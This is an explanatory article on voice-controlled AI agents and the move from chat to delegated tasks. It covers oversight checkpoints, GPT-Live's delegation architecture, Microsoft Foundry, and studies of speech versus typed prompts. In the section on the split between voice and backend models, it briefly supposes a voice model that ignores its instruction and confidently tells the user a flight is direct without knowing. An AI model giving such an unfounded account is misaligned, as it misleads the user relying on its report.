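# Voice control of AI agents and the shift from chat to delegated tasks

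## From conversation to delegated work

Voice control of AI agents means giving software a task aloud and leaving it to do the work. The software runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most people first used these models as chatbots, typing a question and reading the answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools (files, browsers, other software) over many steps to reach a goal. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and letting it choose and carry out the steps. Programmers adopted agents first. During 2026, the companies offered agents to office workers and to people on their phones, and added voice control.

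Most use of Claude was still conversation in mid-2025, according to Anthropic's June report on usage (2026), which describes a move toward long-running agentic tasks. This move affects oversight, meaning everything a person does to notice, prevent or correct an agent's unwanted actions. In a chat, much of this oversight happens without anyone planning it.

### One trip, rearranged twice

A consultant has a flight to Chicago on Wednesday, a hotel room for that night, a dinner reservation and a client meeting on Thursday. The client postpones the meeting to Friday. She says, "Move my Chicago trip forward a day."

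Suppose she types this into a chat, where she and the model take turns and the model only produces text. She has to make any changes outside the chat herself. The reply lists flights on Tuesday. She sees that the model took "forward" to mean "earlier", corrects it, and gets a list for Thursday. She picks a more expensive flight because it is direct. On the airline's website, she sees the change fee before she pays it. She phones the hotel, then asks the model to draft a note to the client, softens one sentence and sends the note.

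Now suppose she says the same sentence to an agent with access to her email, calendar and browser, and puts her phone away. The agent finds the booking, moves the flight to Tuesday, accepts the fare difference, cancels the hotel room, books another one, moves the dinner and writes to the client and two colleagues. It may take dozens of actions before she sends a second message, and she next has a chance to notice the misreading when it reports that the trip is now on Tuesday.

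The misunderstanding is the same in both versions. In the chat she could correct it by typing one line, but in the delegated task a flight, a hotel room and three emails already depend on it. Delegating the task also removed other chances to check the work. She never chose between flights, so her dislike of connections, which she had not thought to mention, did not affect the booking. She did not see the fee before paying it or read the note before the client did.

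Some of this loss is intended, since a person who inspects dozens of steps saves little work by delegating. The checks in a chat are also imperfect, because she could have pasted the draft into an email without reading it. But a delegated task goes ahead unless something stops it, without the action from her that each consequence required in the chat.

Designers can put some of the checks back. The agent can ask a clarifying question when the request leaves something open, show an approval prompt (a request for permission before a particular action), or report progress while the task runs. When it launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer office tasks, OpenAI (2026) told users that they could follow the agent's progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions. But these checks work only if designers build them and someone is there to respond. Many agents also offer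 auto-approve, a setting that lets them act without asking about each action.

### An older argument about control

Interface designers were arguing about delegating tasks to software long before language models. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated it at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, published in the magazine *interactions*, recounts the debate. Shneiderman defended what he called direct manipulation, in which the objects of interest stay on the screen and the user acts on them in small, quick, reversible steps. In his example, a traveler drags a trip along a calendar and watches the available flights change. He thought users want to feel in command and should stay responsible for the outcome, and he doubted that software guessing at their wishes would be predictable enough.

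Maes answered that people already had more to deal with on their computers than they could attend to, and that the load was growing. She argued that they would need software that knew their habits and worked in the background. She did not propose abolishing the visible interface, and she accepted that users must be able to understand and control an agent, so her position was closer to Shneiderman's than the title suggests. Speech strengthens Shneiderman's side of the argument, because a purely spoken exchange shows the user no objects.

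*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), then replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upward it acts without consulting the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

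The chat about Chicago is at about level 3. An agent that stops for approval works at level 5, and auto-approve moves it to level 7 or beyond. The paper also splits a task into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each part can have its own level. This split is probably more useful for agents than the scale itself. An agent could search every flight to Chicago unsupervised and still stop for approval before paying for one, so neither "autonomous" nor "supervised" would accurately describe the whole agent.

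In *18 Predictions for 2026*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2026) forecast a shift from "Conversational UI", in which a person asks an AI a question, to "Delegative UI", in which the person assigns it a goal. Nielsen's *Intent by Discovery* describes the user's new role as that of a supervisor, who states the result and leaves the system to determine the procedure. Nielsen (2025) had already argued in *Slow AI* that agents that run for hours or days do away with turn-taking, and that users forget the context while they wait. In the January forecast, he also expected most use of agents in 2026 to come from businesses, which can be checked against the usage figures.

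### Three things called "voice"

A traveler who "uses voice" might be doing any of three things, and they leave her with different amounts of control.

Dictation turns speech into text that the user can read and edit before sending. In Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the words appear at the cursor and are not sent immediately, according to GitHub's *Use voice input with Copilot CLI*. An optional command removes false starts and applies corrections the speaker made along the way. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, also waits by default: the user holds the space bar, speaks, reads the transcript and presses Enter. Anthropic documents two ways to skip this review. In "tap" mode, the second tap ends the recording and sends the text if it is at least three words long. A setting called autoSubmit does the same when the user releases the key. With either option,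 a request such as "Move my Chicago trip forward a day" would go straight to the agent, and the user could check the transcript only afterward.

In a spoken conversation, a voice model listens to the user and talks back. ChatGPT Voice works this way, and since July 2026 it has run on GPT-Live, which can pass harder questions to a stronger model in the background. If it answers a question about flights wrongly, the user can still decide not to act on the answer.

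Directing agents by voice is different because the speech starts or alters work that changes files, bookings or messages. According to OpenAI's release notes for the desktop version, quoted by 9to5Mac, users can ask ChatGPT to "start, check, or steer work in other threads". The categories overlap. For example, a Claude Code user can dictate to a session running in the background, which delegates work by voice but through a written instruction the user has had the chance to read.

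More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). This is the best-known usage figure for voice, but it combines different kinds of use and does not show how many people delegate tasks by voice. OpenAI's examples are hands-free everyday help, language practice, bedtime stories and chatting on the commute. The figure dates from July 8, two weeks before ChatGPT Voice could direct agents on the desktop.

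### The products of 2026

ChatGPT Work followed on July 9. On July 23, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Voice to subscribers in its desktop apps for macOS and Windows. According to the announcement, reproduced in *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks* (Rao, 2026), users could use speech alone to operate the computer and instruct several agents at work in ChatGPT Work or Codex. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, though people also use it for other work.

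Two months later, on September 23, OpenAI announced that users could start work such as drafting documents or summarizing email by voice from a mobile device and continue it at a desk, as Сизов reported in *Мобільний додаток ChatGPT отримує функції голосового керування агентами* (2026). OpenAI's help pages now list Voice in Work on the web, iOS and Android, while OpenAI offers Voice in Codex through the desktop app. The consultant can therefore start the whole rearrangement from a taxi, where she is least likely to monitor it.

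Anthropic's agent for office work, Cowork, used to be a separate mode that the user chose. On September 16, Anthropic (2026) began making everything Cowork does available from any conversation, starting with its Pro and Max plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, every conversation now starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them, with permission to work on files the user has chosen. OpenAI still keeps chat and work in separate spaces.

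With the merged design, people don't have to know in advance which kind of help they need. But opening a tab named "Work" gives users some idea that what follows may have effects outside the conversation, and a single window removes that signal. The agent can switch from talking to acting in the middle of a thread, and the user depends on the permission step to notice.

### How much use is delegation?

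How far use has shifted from chat to delegated work depends heavily on whether one counts people or output. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks before June 11, 2026. Most of the team worked for OpenAI and had access to its usage data. They measured output in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

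| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | almost all | 99.8% |

So delegation was rare among individuals, and in organizations a minority of users generated most of the text. This fits Nielsen's guess that businesses would lead. However, token counts overstate the importance of agents, because an agent writes a great deal on its way to a result, while a chat that settles an important question may be short. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which gives a similar 64% for business customers in June, calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value. Product names are also only a rough guide to whether work was delegated, since about a fifth of ChatGPT turns used some tool and about two fifths of Codex turns used none.

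The number of people using agents has risen quickly since then. Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 10 million weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and had more than 35 million by the end of September, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is equivalent to about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reports in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

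People are also delegating larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues took a small sample of individual Codex users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The model based its estimates on the text of the requests, so I trust the direction of the change more than its exact size.

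In the same data, the first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People tend to hand over the big job at the start and refine it afterwards. This matters for control because they give the instruction with the largest consequences before they have seen the agent do anything.

Anthropic's data suggest that the product shapes how much people delegate. When someone used Claude's chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation took 13 rounds. In Claude Code the median session had a single human prompt, though Anthropic found the requests similar. Claude Code sessions also scored an average of 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of how much the model decided for itself, and a gap remained when the model was the same. The comparison cannot rule out that people who already prefer to delegate choose Claude Code.

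Back-and-forth has not obviously declined where people go to chat. Anthropic (2026) noted a slight rise in "augmentation", or collaborative use, on Claude's website. PPC Land's report on the study gives the share as 53% of conversations in February 2026, up from 52% the previous November. The opposite category, "automation", is a poor measure of delegation because it includes users who read every reply, such as someone who asks for an edited email and then for a more casual one. On this evidence, delegation has grown mostly alongside chat, in products built for delegation. The September merger will make that harder to track because one Claude conversation can now include both chat and delegated work.

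These figures show how fast delegation is growing, but not how much of it people do by voice, because none of them separates spoken requests from typed ones.

### The stages of a delegated task

A spoken task like the Chicago trip has six stages: speak, hand over, specify, permit, monitor and check. The consultant speaks, and the system has to recognize her words correctly. The voice model hands the request over to a backend agent, the model or agent that reasons and uses tools. She has to specify what "forward" means and how much she values a direct flight, either at the outset or when the agent asks. She permits some actions, perhaps searching her inbox, and may want to withhold permission for others, such as making a payment. While the agent works, she can monitor it and interrupt if she hears "Tuesday". Then she checks the flight, the hotel and the messages against what she wanted, though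 the airline may have sold her old seat by then.

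## How a voice model listens, talks and hands work to an agent

When the consultant says "Move my Chicago trip forward a day", the system has to turn her speech into a request that an agent can work on, then turn the agent's results into speech. Engineers have built this in three main ways, and each loses something different.

### From turns to continuous speech

A cascaded system chains a speech-to-text model, a language model and a text-to-speech model. The first transcribes the consultant's speech, the second generates a reply from the transcript, and the third reads the reply aloud. According to OpenAI, the original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. The language model doesn't receive anything the transcript omits. If the consultant says "forward" doubtfully, half asking, the model receives the same seven words as if she had said it firmly. The chain also takes time because the models run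 one after another.

The cascade is easier to oversee, though, because it produces text between stages that software can read, store or hold back. OpenAI's *Voice agents* still recommends this design to developers who want to run policy checks before the agent responds, or to generate speech only after the system has an approved answer.

A turn-based speech model takes in audio and produces audio, which preserves tone. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way. But the model can't start until a much smaller model, the turn detector, has decided that the user has finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the detector cuts the user off if it guesses too soon and makes the reply feel sluggish if it guesses too late. OpenAI adds that because detection relied on silence, a short pause or background noise could be mistaken for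 the end of a turn. People tend to pause while they work out what they mean. Suppose the consultant says "Move my Chicago trip forward a day", thinks for a moment, and adds "so, to Thursday". The detector may end her turn after "day", and the model then starts working on the ambiguous half of the sentence. Earlier cascaded systems had the same weakness, since they also waited for a turn to end.

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. It takes in and produces audio continuously, and many times a second it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. GPT-Live is one example. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, names several predecessors to GPT-Live: Moshi, a full-duplex model that the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, and pairings of a talking model with a reasoning model from Alibaba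 and Thinking Machines Lab.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than previous turn-based systems in early tests by Speak, a language-learning company. The figure comes from an OpenAI customer and appears in OpenAI's own product announcement. Language learners also pause a lot, so someone giving an agent a quick errand would probably notice a smaller difference.

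A text agent or a cascade can check a whole answer before the user receives any of it, but because GPT-Live is full-duplex, it may be halfway through a sentence while the check is still running. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* warns developers that holding back a backend result will not pause all speech. A developer who needs to approve every sentence has to delay the audio in the application's own player, which loses some of the speed advantage.

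### Inside GPT-Live

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* noted that OpenAI did not disclose the size or internal design of the GPT-Live models at launch. Uberti and Malkani, who work on the system at OpenAI, do describe what surrounds the voice model. Audio travels between the user's device and the voice model on its own fast path. Reasoning, tool use and saving the conversation happen on a separate, asynchronous path, so the audio never waits for them.

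Much of the engineering went into keeping the audio smooth. A slow airline website can delay the answer about the flight, but it can't make the voice stutter. OpenAI's engineers rewrote the audio path in the programming language Go, and audio frames at the 95th percentile now arrive as smoothly as the median frame did in the old Python version. When network packets are late, the software can stretch the sound slightly to cover the gap, then speed up playback to catch up.

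This also removes a clue that users had in a cascade, where a long silence suggested that something was slow or stuck. GPT-Live can sound equally fluent whether the backend is making progress or waiting for a page that will never load.

When a voice session begins, the server also opens a session with the backend model and loads the opening context of the conversation into it, so the model has already processed its prompt before the first request. The server keeps this session available throughout the conversation and sends later requests to it. To get a useful answer sooner, Uberti and Malkani also adjusted how much the backend reasons, how much it can write and how many rounds of tool calls it makes. These choices suit a question about the weather, but the same settings also affect how carefully the agent works on a task like rearranging a trip. ChatGPT users can favor care over speed by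 choosing Medium or High reasoning instead of Instant.

Long conversations are also difficult because a model can hold only so much context. The developer version has a limit of 128,000 tokens, including both text and audio, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. Compaction shortens the older part of the context, but it takes time, and the model then has to process the shortened context from scratch. If the voice model stopped to do this, the user would hear a gap. So the system keeps one instance talking while it prepares a second with the compacted context, and switches over when the second is ready.

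In the developer version, this happens once the context is more than 90% full. The replacement receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history, consisting of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones. The user hears no break, as the engineers intended, so the consultant would get no sign if her early remark that she can't fly before nine had dropped out of the voice model's context. OpenAI advises developers to keep important facts and confirmed actions in their own application and supply them again when needed.

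A server also has to construct the written record of a full-duplex conversation. The speech has no clean turns, but ChatGPT's chat window, its analytics and parts of its safety systems still need them. The server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is. The newest message stays provisional, and its words, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. A murmured "mm-hmm" from the assistant usually shouldn't become a separate message, but a substantive interjection often should. Once one speaker's turn has lasted long enough, the server makes the message final. The chat window shows the provisional version, and the analytics system receives the final one.

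The consultant can read her dictated words before the agent gets them, whereas delegated work in GPT-Live can begin while the text is still changing.

### One delegation, event by event

The voice model relies on a prompt from the developer to identify requests that need the backend. The prompt lists what the backend can do and when to use it. For such a request, the model generates a special marker, separate from its speech, that starts the handover. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* points out that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any backend work has started.

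The next steps depend on who runs the backend. Under what OpenAI calls client delegation, the developer's application runs it. Under Responses delegation, named after OpenAI's programming interface for its models, OpenAI's service runs it. The developer chooses one when creating a session and has to start a new session to change it. Client delegation makes more of the work visible, so this example assumes a travel company has built the consultant's assistant that way. The sequence below applies the steps in OpenAI's developer guide to her request.

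1. As she speaks, the application receives a stream of `session.input_transcript.delta` events. Each contains a fragment of text, perhaps "Move my Chicago" and then " trip forward", with approximate start and end times in milliseconds.
2. The voice model generates its marker, and the application receives `session.delegation.created`. This event contains an identifier, a time and a note that the application is to handle the work. It does not contain her words or any description of the task.
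3. The application works out what she wants from the transcript and its own records, and writes a request for the backend agent.
4. The agent searches for flights and calls whatever tools it needs, while the application enforces permissions. The voice model can go on talking to her.
5. When a result comes back, the application checks whether the request has changed in the meantime. If she has said "no, Thursday", it discards the result for Tuesday.
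6. The application sends a result that is still current to the voice model in a `session.commentary.append` event, along with the identifier from step 2.
7. It receives `session.commentary.appended` in return. By OpenAI's estimate the text has now reached the voice model, but this does not establish that the model has said it or that the user has heard it.
8. The voice model puts the result into its own words, and the consultant's phone plays the audio.

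The check in step 5 prevents the voice model from announcing an outdated result, but it cannot undo a booking the agent has already made, as OpenAI notes of similar code. The application needs another check immediately before the agent changes anything.

A request's meaning is most likely to change in step 3. The delegation event can arrive before the system has transcribed the whole sentence, and even a complete sentence may mean little without the earlier conversation. In OpenAI's example, a caller to a repair company says, "Actually, Friday instead." The application turns this into a short brief for the agent, which quotes the caller and adds the application's own interpretation and records. The brief states the current request (find an appointment on Friday in the caller's time zone) and notes that Thursday at 2 PM was offered earlier, that the caller has not confirmed a Friday slot,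 and that this is revision 2 of the task.

OpenAI recommends leaving the interpretation to the backend model and warns against keyword lists and exact-phrase rules. The word "yes" may confirm an appointment, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion, and a program that searches for "yes" can't tell which. In its sample prompt for the backend, OpenAI also warns that transcripts can contain mistakes and unfinished phrases, and instructs the model to ask about unclear details instead of guessing.

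The consultant's sentence shows why this may not be enough. Even with a perfect transcript, the application could write "Current request: move the trip to Tuesday" and leave the doubt about "forward" out of the brief. An agent given a clear request for Tuesday has little reason to ask about it, unless the application also passes on her original words.

Some applications will start work before the delegation event. They can read transcript fragments as they come in and check flights while the user is still talking, which saves time if the guess is right. OpenAI advises discarding lookups that later speech has made obsolete. An unneeded search for Tuesday flights does no harm, but starting a payment this early would be dangerous.

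### When OpenAI's service prepares the request

Under Responses delegation, the developer chooses a backend model and its tools. OpenAI's service gives that model the relevant part of the conversation, so the developer no longer has to write a brief from transcript fragments.

The application still receives `session.delegation.created`, now with an identifier for the backend's response, followed by reports of the backend's activity, each wrapped in a `response.event`. OpenAI runs hosted tools such as web search and returns their results automatically. When the backend calls one of the developer's own tools, the application receives a function call with a name, arguments and an identifier. The application runs the function, returns the result under the same identifier, and then sends a separate `response.create` command to resume the backend. The backend can't continue until the application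 has returned results for all pending calls.

For the Chicago trip, one of these calls might be a request to run `change_flight` with Tuesday's date. The arguments can reveal a misunderstanding before the request reaches the airline, because they show how the system interpreted "forward". An application could read the date back to the consultant, but it has to do so before it runs the function, since the backend's final answer can go straight to the voice model without passing through the application.

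| | Responses delegation | Client delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the backend's context | OpenAI's service | The application |
| Possible backends | Supported OpenAI models | Any model, agent or service |
| Runs the developer's own tools | The application | The application |
| Review of results before the voice model gets them | Not built in | The application can check, edit or discard them |
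| Voice session closes during a task | A response waiting for a tool result cannot continue | The application decides whether work goes on |

The last row matters when a user hangs up before the agent has finished. If the agent has moved her flight but is still waiting for the result of the hotel change, closing a session with Responses delegation can leave the trip half rearranged. With client delegation, the agent can finish the work after the call, but it may also keep making changes when she is no longer listening. OpenAI tells developers to finish any Responses work they need before they close the session.

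OpenAI suggests starting with Responses delegation if the developer wants the service to manage requests, and using client delegation if the developer wants to run an existing workflow or review results. For a travel agent that spends the user's money, reviewing results seems worth the extra work of client delegation. However, that work includes reconstructing the request, which a carelessly written application could do worse than OpenAI's service would.

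In both arrangements, GPT-Live hears the caller, but delegation does not automatically send the audio to the backend, according to OpenAI. If a decision depends on sound, such as whether a person or a recorded greeting has answered the phone, the developer has to send a copy of the audio to another model that can process it. A cascaded system loses the caller's tone at the start, while here the tone reaches the voice model but is usually lost at the handover. The doubt in the consultant's "forward" can affect how the voice model replies to her, but the agent that changes the flight works from text.

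### What the application can send back

Results also have to get back from the agent to the voice model, and the developer has to specify how the voice model should use each piece of text. GPT-Live accepts three kinds of update during a conversation.

Commentary is text for the model to say aloud, such as "Your flight is now on Thursday at 9:40". The application sends it in a `session.commentary.append` event. The model paraphrases it, so the consultant may hear different words.

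Thinking updates, sent with the `session.thinking.append` event, supply facts that the model should hold silently and use if they become relevant. While the agent is still searching, the application might send "Checking Thursday flights. Nothing has been changed yet." The voice model can then answer if the consultant asks how the search is going, but otherwise it need not mention it. The update's second sentence is worth including because it gives the model an explicit reason not to announce a change too early. OpenAI's example of a progress update ends similarly.

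An application can change how the model behaves by sending it instructions with `session.instructions.append`. For example, after blocking a request, the application can tell the model to stop discussing the request and explain that it can't help. The model may stop mid-sentence to comply. But the instruction goes only to the voice model, so any work already under way continues until the application stops it.

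Each update can hold up to 500 tokens, a few paragraphs at most. If a developer confuses the categories, the assistant may, for example, never mention a final booking because it was sent as a silent fact. The categories only guide the model. OpenAI warns that the assistant may repeat information from any of the three, so passwords and other secrets should stay in the backend. It recommends playing a recording when exact wording matters, as in a legal disclosure. LiveKit, which makes software for live audio applications, notes that developers can add to GPT-Live's context but can't change or delete what is already there. If the application has sent a wrong departure time, it has to send a correction and rely on the model to use the newer fact.

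GPT-Live can automatically acknowledge a delegated request with something like "I'll look into that". An application can cancel this by sending a thinking update, even an empty one, before the model generates the acknowledgment. But according to OpenAI, any thinking or commentary update cancels all the acknowledgments pending in that session. If the consultant has asked for a new flight and a new dinner reservation in quick succession, an update about the flight could cancel the acknowledgment for the dinner. She might then repeat the dinner request, and the application would have to recognize it as a duplicate.

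### A similar division at Microsoft

Microsoft's November 2026 guide, *Build a dual-mode voice agent in Microsoft Foundry with native subagents*, describes much the same division of work on Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. A "frontline" agent listens, takes turns, answers simple questions and tells the caller what will happen next. A backend agent does one focused job, such as reviewing the evidence about a network fault for a telephone company. The backend agent never speaks to the caller, and the frontline agent does not transfer the call to it.

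The handover is more specific than GPT-Live's because the developer names a particular backend agent in a setting called `subagent_config`. Foundry invokes that agent when the conversational model delegates. No separate model sorts the requests. As with GPT-Live, the conversational model has to judge whether it can answer directly, using its instructions and a description of the backend agent. If it judges badly, it may answer a question about the fault from general knowledge and never consult the agent that has the evidence.

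Microsoft's frontline agent can be either a speech-to-speech model or a cascade, so handing work to a separate agent does not require a full-duplex voice model. A company that wants to inspect every transcript can keep its cascade and still let the caller talk while a slower agent works, though the conversation will be stiffer.

The two companies' systems can also be combined. On November 18, Microsoft announced that its voice agents were generally available and that one of the voice models on offer, GPT-Live-1, could pass tasks to agents built in Foundry. Foundry keeps a turn-by-turn trace of each conversation, so a developer can see whether a delay came from speech recognition, the model, a tool or the synthetic voice. A developer who has turned on audio and transcript capture can also replay the conversation. These records help the company find out afterwards what went wrong, but the caller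 hears only the voice and can't see the trace.

### One voice, two models

The most obvious benefit of the split is that the user can keep talking while the agent works. The consultant can add that she wants an aisle seat while the agent is still looking for flights, and the voice model can pass this on as a change to the task. With a single model that handles one turn at a time, she would have to wait or interrupt the work.

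The split also lets developers improve or replace the backend without changing the voice. GPT-Live launched in July with GPT-5.5 as its backend. In its guide, OpenAI now suggests starting with GPT-6 Luna and using GPT-6 Sol for more complex tasks. With client delegation, the backend can also come from another company. A business can use a cheaper model to move appointments and a stronger one to handle complicated complaints. The voice layer costs $0.05 a minute at OpenAI's September price, and the backend is billed separately.

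But this flexibility means that the user can learn little from the voice about the agent acting for her. The same calm, friendly voice could be used with a careful agent one week and a faster, less careful one the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. At launch, the voice models could not execute code and had no broad access to tools of their own. This limits the harm the voice model can do by itself, so most of the risk in a delegated task comes from the backend agent and the application around it.

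The other drawback is that the voice model has only what it hears and what the backend or the application sends it. In a code excerpt that accompanied the OpenAI launch, an application connects GPT-Live to the programming agent Codex. Codex can read the project's files but not change them, and the application instructs it to reply "in two short spoken sentences". Codex may read dozens of files to answer a spoken question about a large program, but the voice model receives only the two-sentence reply, so the user hears only what Codex fitted into it.

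The same thing happens when the consultant asks a follow-up question. Suppose the agent has reported that her flight is now on Thursday morning, and she asks whether it is direct. If the report left that out, the voice model has to delegate again, because the agent has access to the booking record and the voice model doesn't. OpenAI's template instructs the voice model to do so and not to guess while it waits. A model that ignored the instruction could tell her the flight was direct without knowing, in the same confident voice.

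## What is lost between the spoken request and the written instruction

The agent that rearranges the Chicago trip usually works from text, even if the consultant never sees a transcript. That text can differ from what she would have typed. Speech recognition may turn "Thursday" into "Tuesday", she may phrase the request more loosely aloud than in writing, and a dictation tool may rewrite her words before sending them. Researchers have begun to measure how much each of these differences hurts the agent's performance. None of them resolves the ambiguity of "forward", which would be just as unclear if she had typed it.

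### How much faster speech is

*Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) supports the claim that speech is three times as fast as typing. In the study, 48 university students copied short phrases on an iPhone, once by voice and once with the on-screen keyboard. In English, they entered 153 words a minute by speaking and 52 by typing. In Mandarin, the figures were 123 and 43. The students sat in a quiet room and used speech recognition from Baidu, which employed two of the researchers at the time. Ruan and colleagues wanted to test both methods under favorable conditions and warned that noise or distraction might change the result. Speech also left slightly more errors in the finished text, 1.30% against 0.79%.

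People who copy a phrase don't have to decide what to say. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) added that step by showing 28 people sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and asking for a sentence about each set. Speech was again more than three times as fast for entering the words, at 116.5 words a minute against 35.1. But people took 11 seconds to prepare before speaking and only 5 before typing. Several explained that they had to think of the whole sentence before speaking. From start to finish, a spoken sentence took 20.8 seconds and a typed one 29.2, a saving of 29%. Nearly everyone preferred speech for copying, but for composing, 14 people preferred typing and 12 preferred speech.

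The advantage is smaller on a full-size keyboard. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues) found that 37,370 volunteers averaged 36.2 words a minute on phones. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) found that about 169,000 volunteers averaged 51.6 on physical keyboards, and the fastest tenth exceeded 78. Both groups were copying sentences, and the keyboard volunteers came from a typing-test website, so they may type faster than most people.

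The sentences that people composed for Foley and colleagues averaged 58 characters. At 51.6 words a minute, typing one takes roughly 13.5 seconds, or 19 with the 5 seconds of preparation, slightly less than the spoken version took. This estimate understates typing time, because people copy faster than they compose. Still, a programmer at a desk probably saves little time by dictating a single line, while the consultant in a taxi, with only her phone, saves more.

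### Whether people tell an agent more aloud

Users such as Nima Sadri say they give agents more context when they talk instead of typing. If so, speech could make requests better as well as faster. The consultant, for example, might mention aloud that she dislikes connections but leave that out of a typed message.

People produce more words when they speak. *Rambler in the Wild* (2025), a diary study of people who wrote by voice with help from a language model, reports large productivity gains. It also reports that speech produced so much text that users needed the model to organize, split and polish it.

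*Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the instructions worked. It followed 919 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students had to describe a small function well enough for a language model to write it correctly. They could type the description or speak it. OpenAI's speech recognizer, Whisper, transcribed speech into the message box, where students could edit the text before sending it. The table gives the share of first prompts that produced working code.

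| Task | Voice, sent unedited | Voice, edited first | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers | 35% | 38% | 52% |
| Add up the even numbers | 38% | 50% | 58% |
| Find the last zero | 31% | 26% | 36% |

The unedited spoken prompts were 7% to 21% longer than the typed ones, but fewer of them worked. The difference was statistically significant for the first two tasks. Riegel and colleagues found no significant difference between edited voice and typing, but only 26 to 35 students edited a spoken prompt on each task, so the study could easily have missed a real one. On the first task, the edited prompts did barely better than the unedited ones.

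The students also chose how to enter their prompts, and 813 of them only typed, so those who tried voice may have differed in other ways. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos in which people build software by describing it to a model, also found that people mainly typed their prompts. One developer who was trying to use voice kept slipping back to the keyboard.

Many students preferred typing because they could plan and revise as they went. "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed", one wrote. But a few found that talking made them think harder about what the code had to do. Others complained about transcription mistakes. So a spoken prompt in this class could have failed because Whisper got a word wrong or because the student had planned it badly, and the success rates don't show which.

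These studies support only part of Sadri's claim. People do say more, but none of the studies measured whether the extra words contained detail that an agent would otherwise have missed.

### The same tasks, spoken and written

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) isolated the speech stage. The study took tasks from two benchmarks for agents that operate computers, converted the written instructions to speech and back to text, and gave that text to an agent. The speech software varied while the agent stayed the same, so any consistent drop in the agent's score should come from changes to the instruction during conversion.

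WildClawBench supplied 60 command-line tasks and OSWorld supplied 351 graphical desktop tasks. Written instructions can rarely be read aloud as they are, so GPT-5.4 first rewrote each one as a script, and people checked that the task had not changed. A filename such as "sales_v2.csv" might become "sales underscore v two dot C S V". Ten speakers recorded every WildClawBench script, and each OSWorld script had five recordings from a pool of 98 people. The recordings total 31.82 hours, with a median length of 114 seconds for WildClawBench and 12 seconds for OSWorld.

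The agent's average scores with the main kinds of input were as follows.

| Input to the agent | WildClawBench (synthetic speech) | OSWorld (human speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Original written instruction | 40.75% | 61.76% |
| Script for speaking, as text | 36.39% | not tested |
| Parakeet, a dedicated speech recognizer | 24.20% | 56.26% |
| Gemini, a language model that accepts audio | 40.84% | 58.87% |
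| GPT-4o | not tested | 58.49% |
| Whisper | not tested | 56.07% |
| Qwen recognizer | not tested | 55.44% |

On WildClawBench, the agent's score fell by about two fifths when it received Parakeet's transcript instead of the written instruction. With Gemini, it did not fall measurably. The choice of speech software therefore mattered far more than whether the instruction was spoken. On OSWorld, every voice interface did worse than text, but they all scored between 55% and 59%. A weaker agent, built on the open model Qwen-3.5-9B, dropped from 41.71% with text to 36.69% with Parakeet.

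The WildClawBench scores come from synthetic speech. Chiba and colleagues had human recordings of the same scripts, but running the agent on all ten recordings of every task would have cost ten times as much, so they used a text-to-speech system instead. A synthetic voice doesn't mumble or restart a sentence, so Gemini's 40.84% doesn't show that a person could dictate the same tasks without loss. It also makes Parakeet's large loss more striking, since the voice was clear and there was no background noise. The likely cause is that the instructions are long and full of paths, filenames and other exact strings. OSWorld requests are much shorter and give a recognizer fewer chances to make a mistake, though the two benchmarks also used different agents.

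Gemini's transcripts scored slightly higher than the scripts they came from. Gemini may have turned "dot C S V" back into ".csv", which would help an agent. The difference may also be due to chance, since both scores varied by more than three points between rounds of runs.

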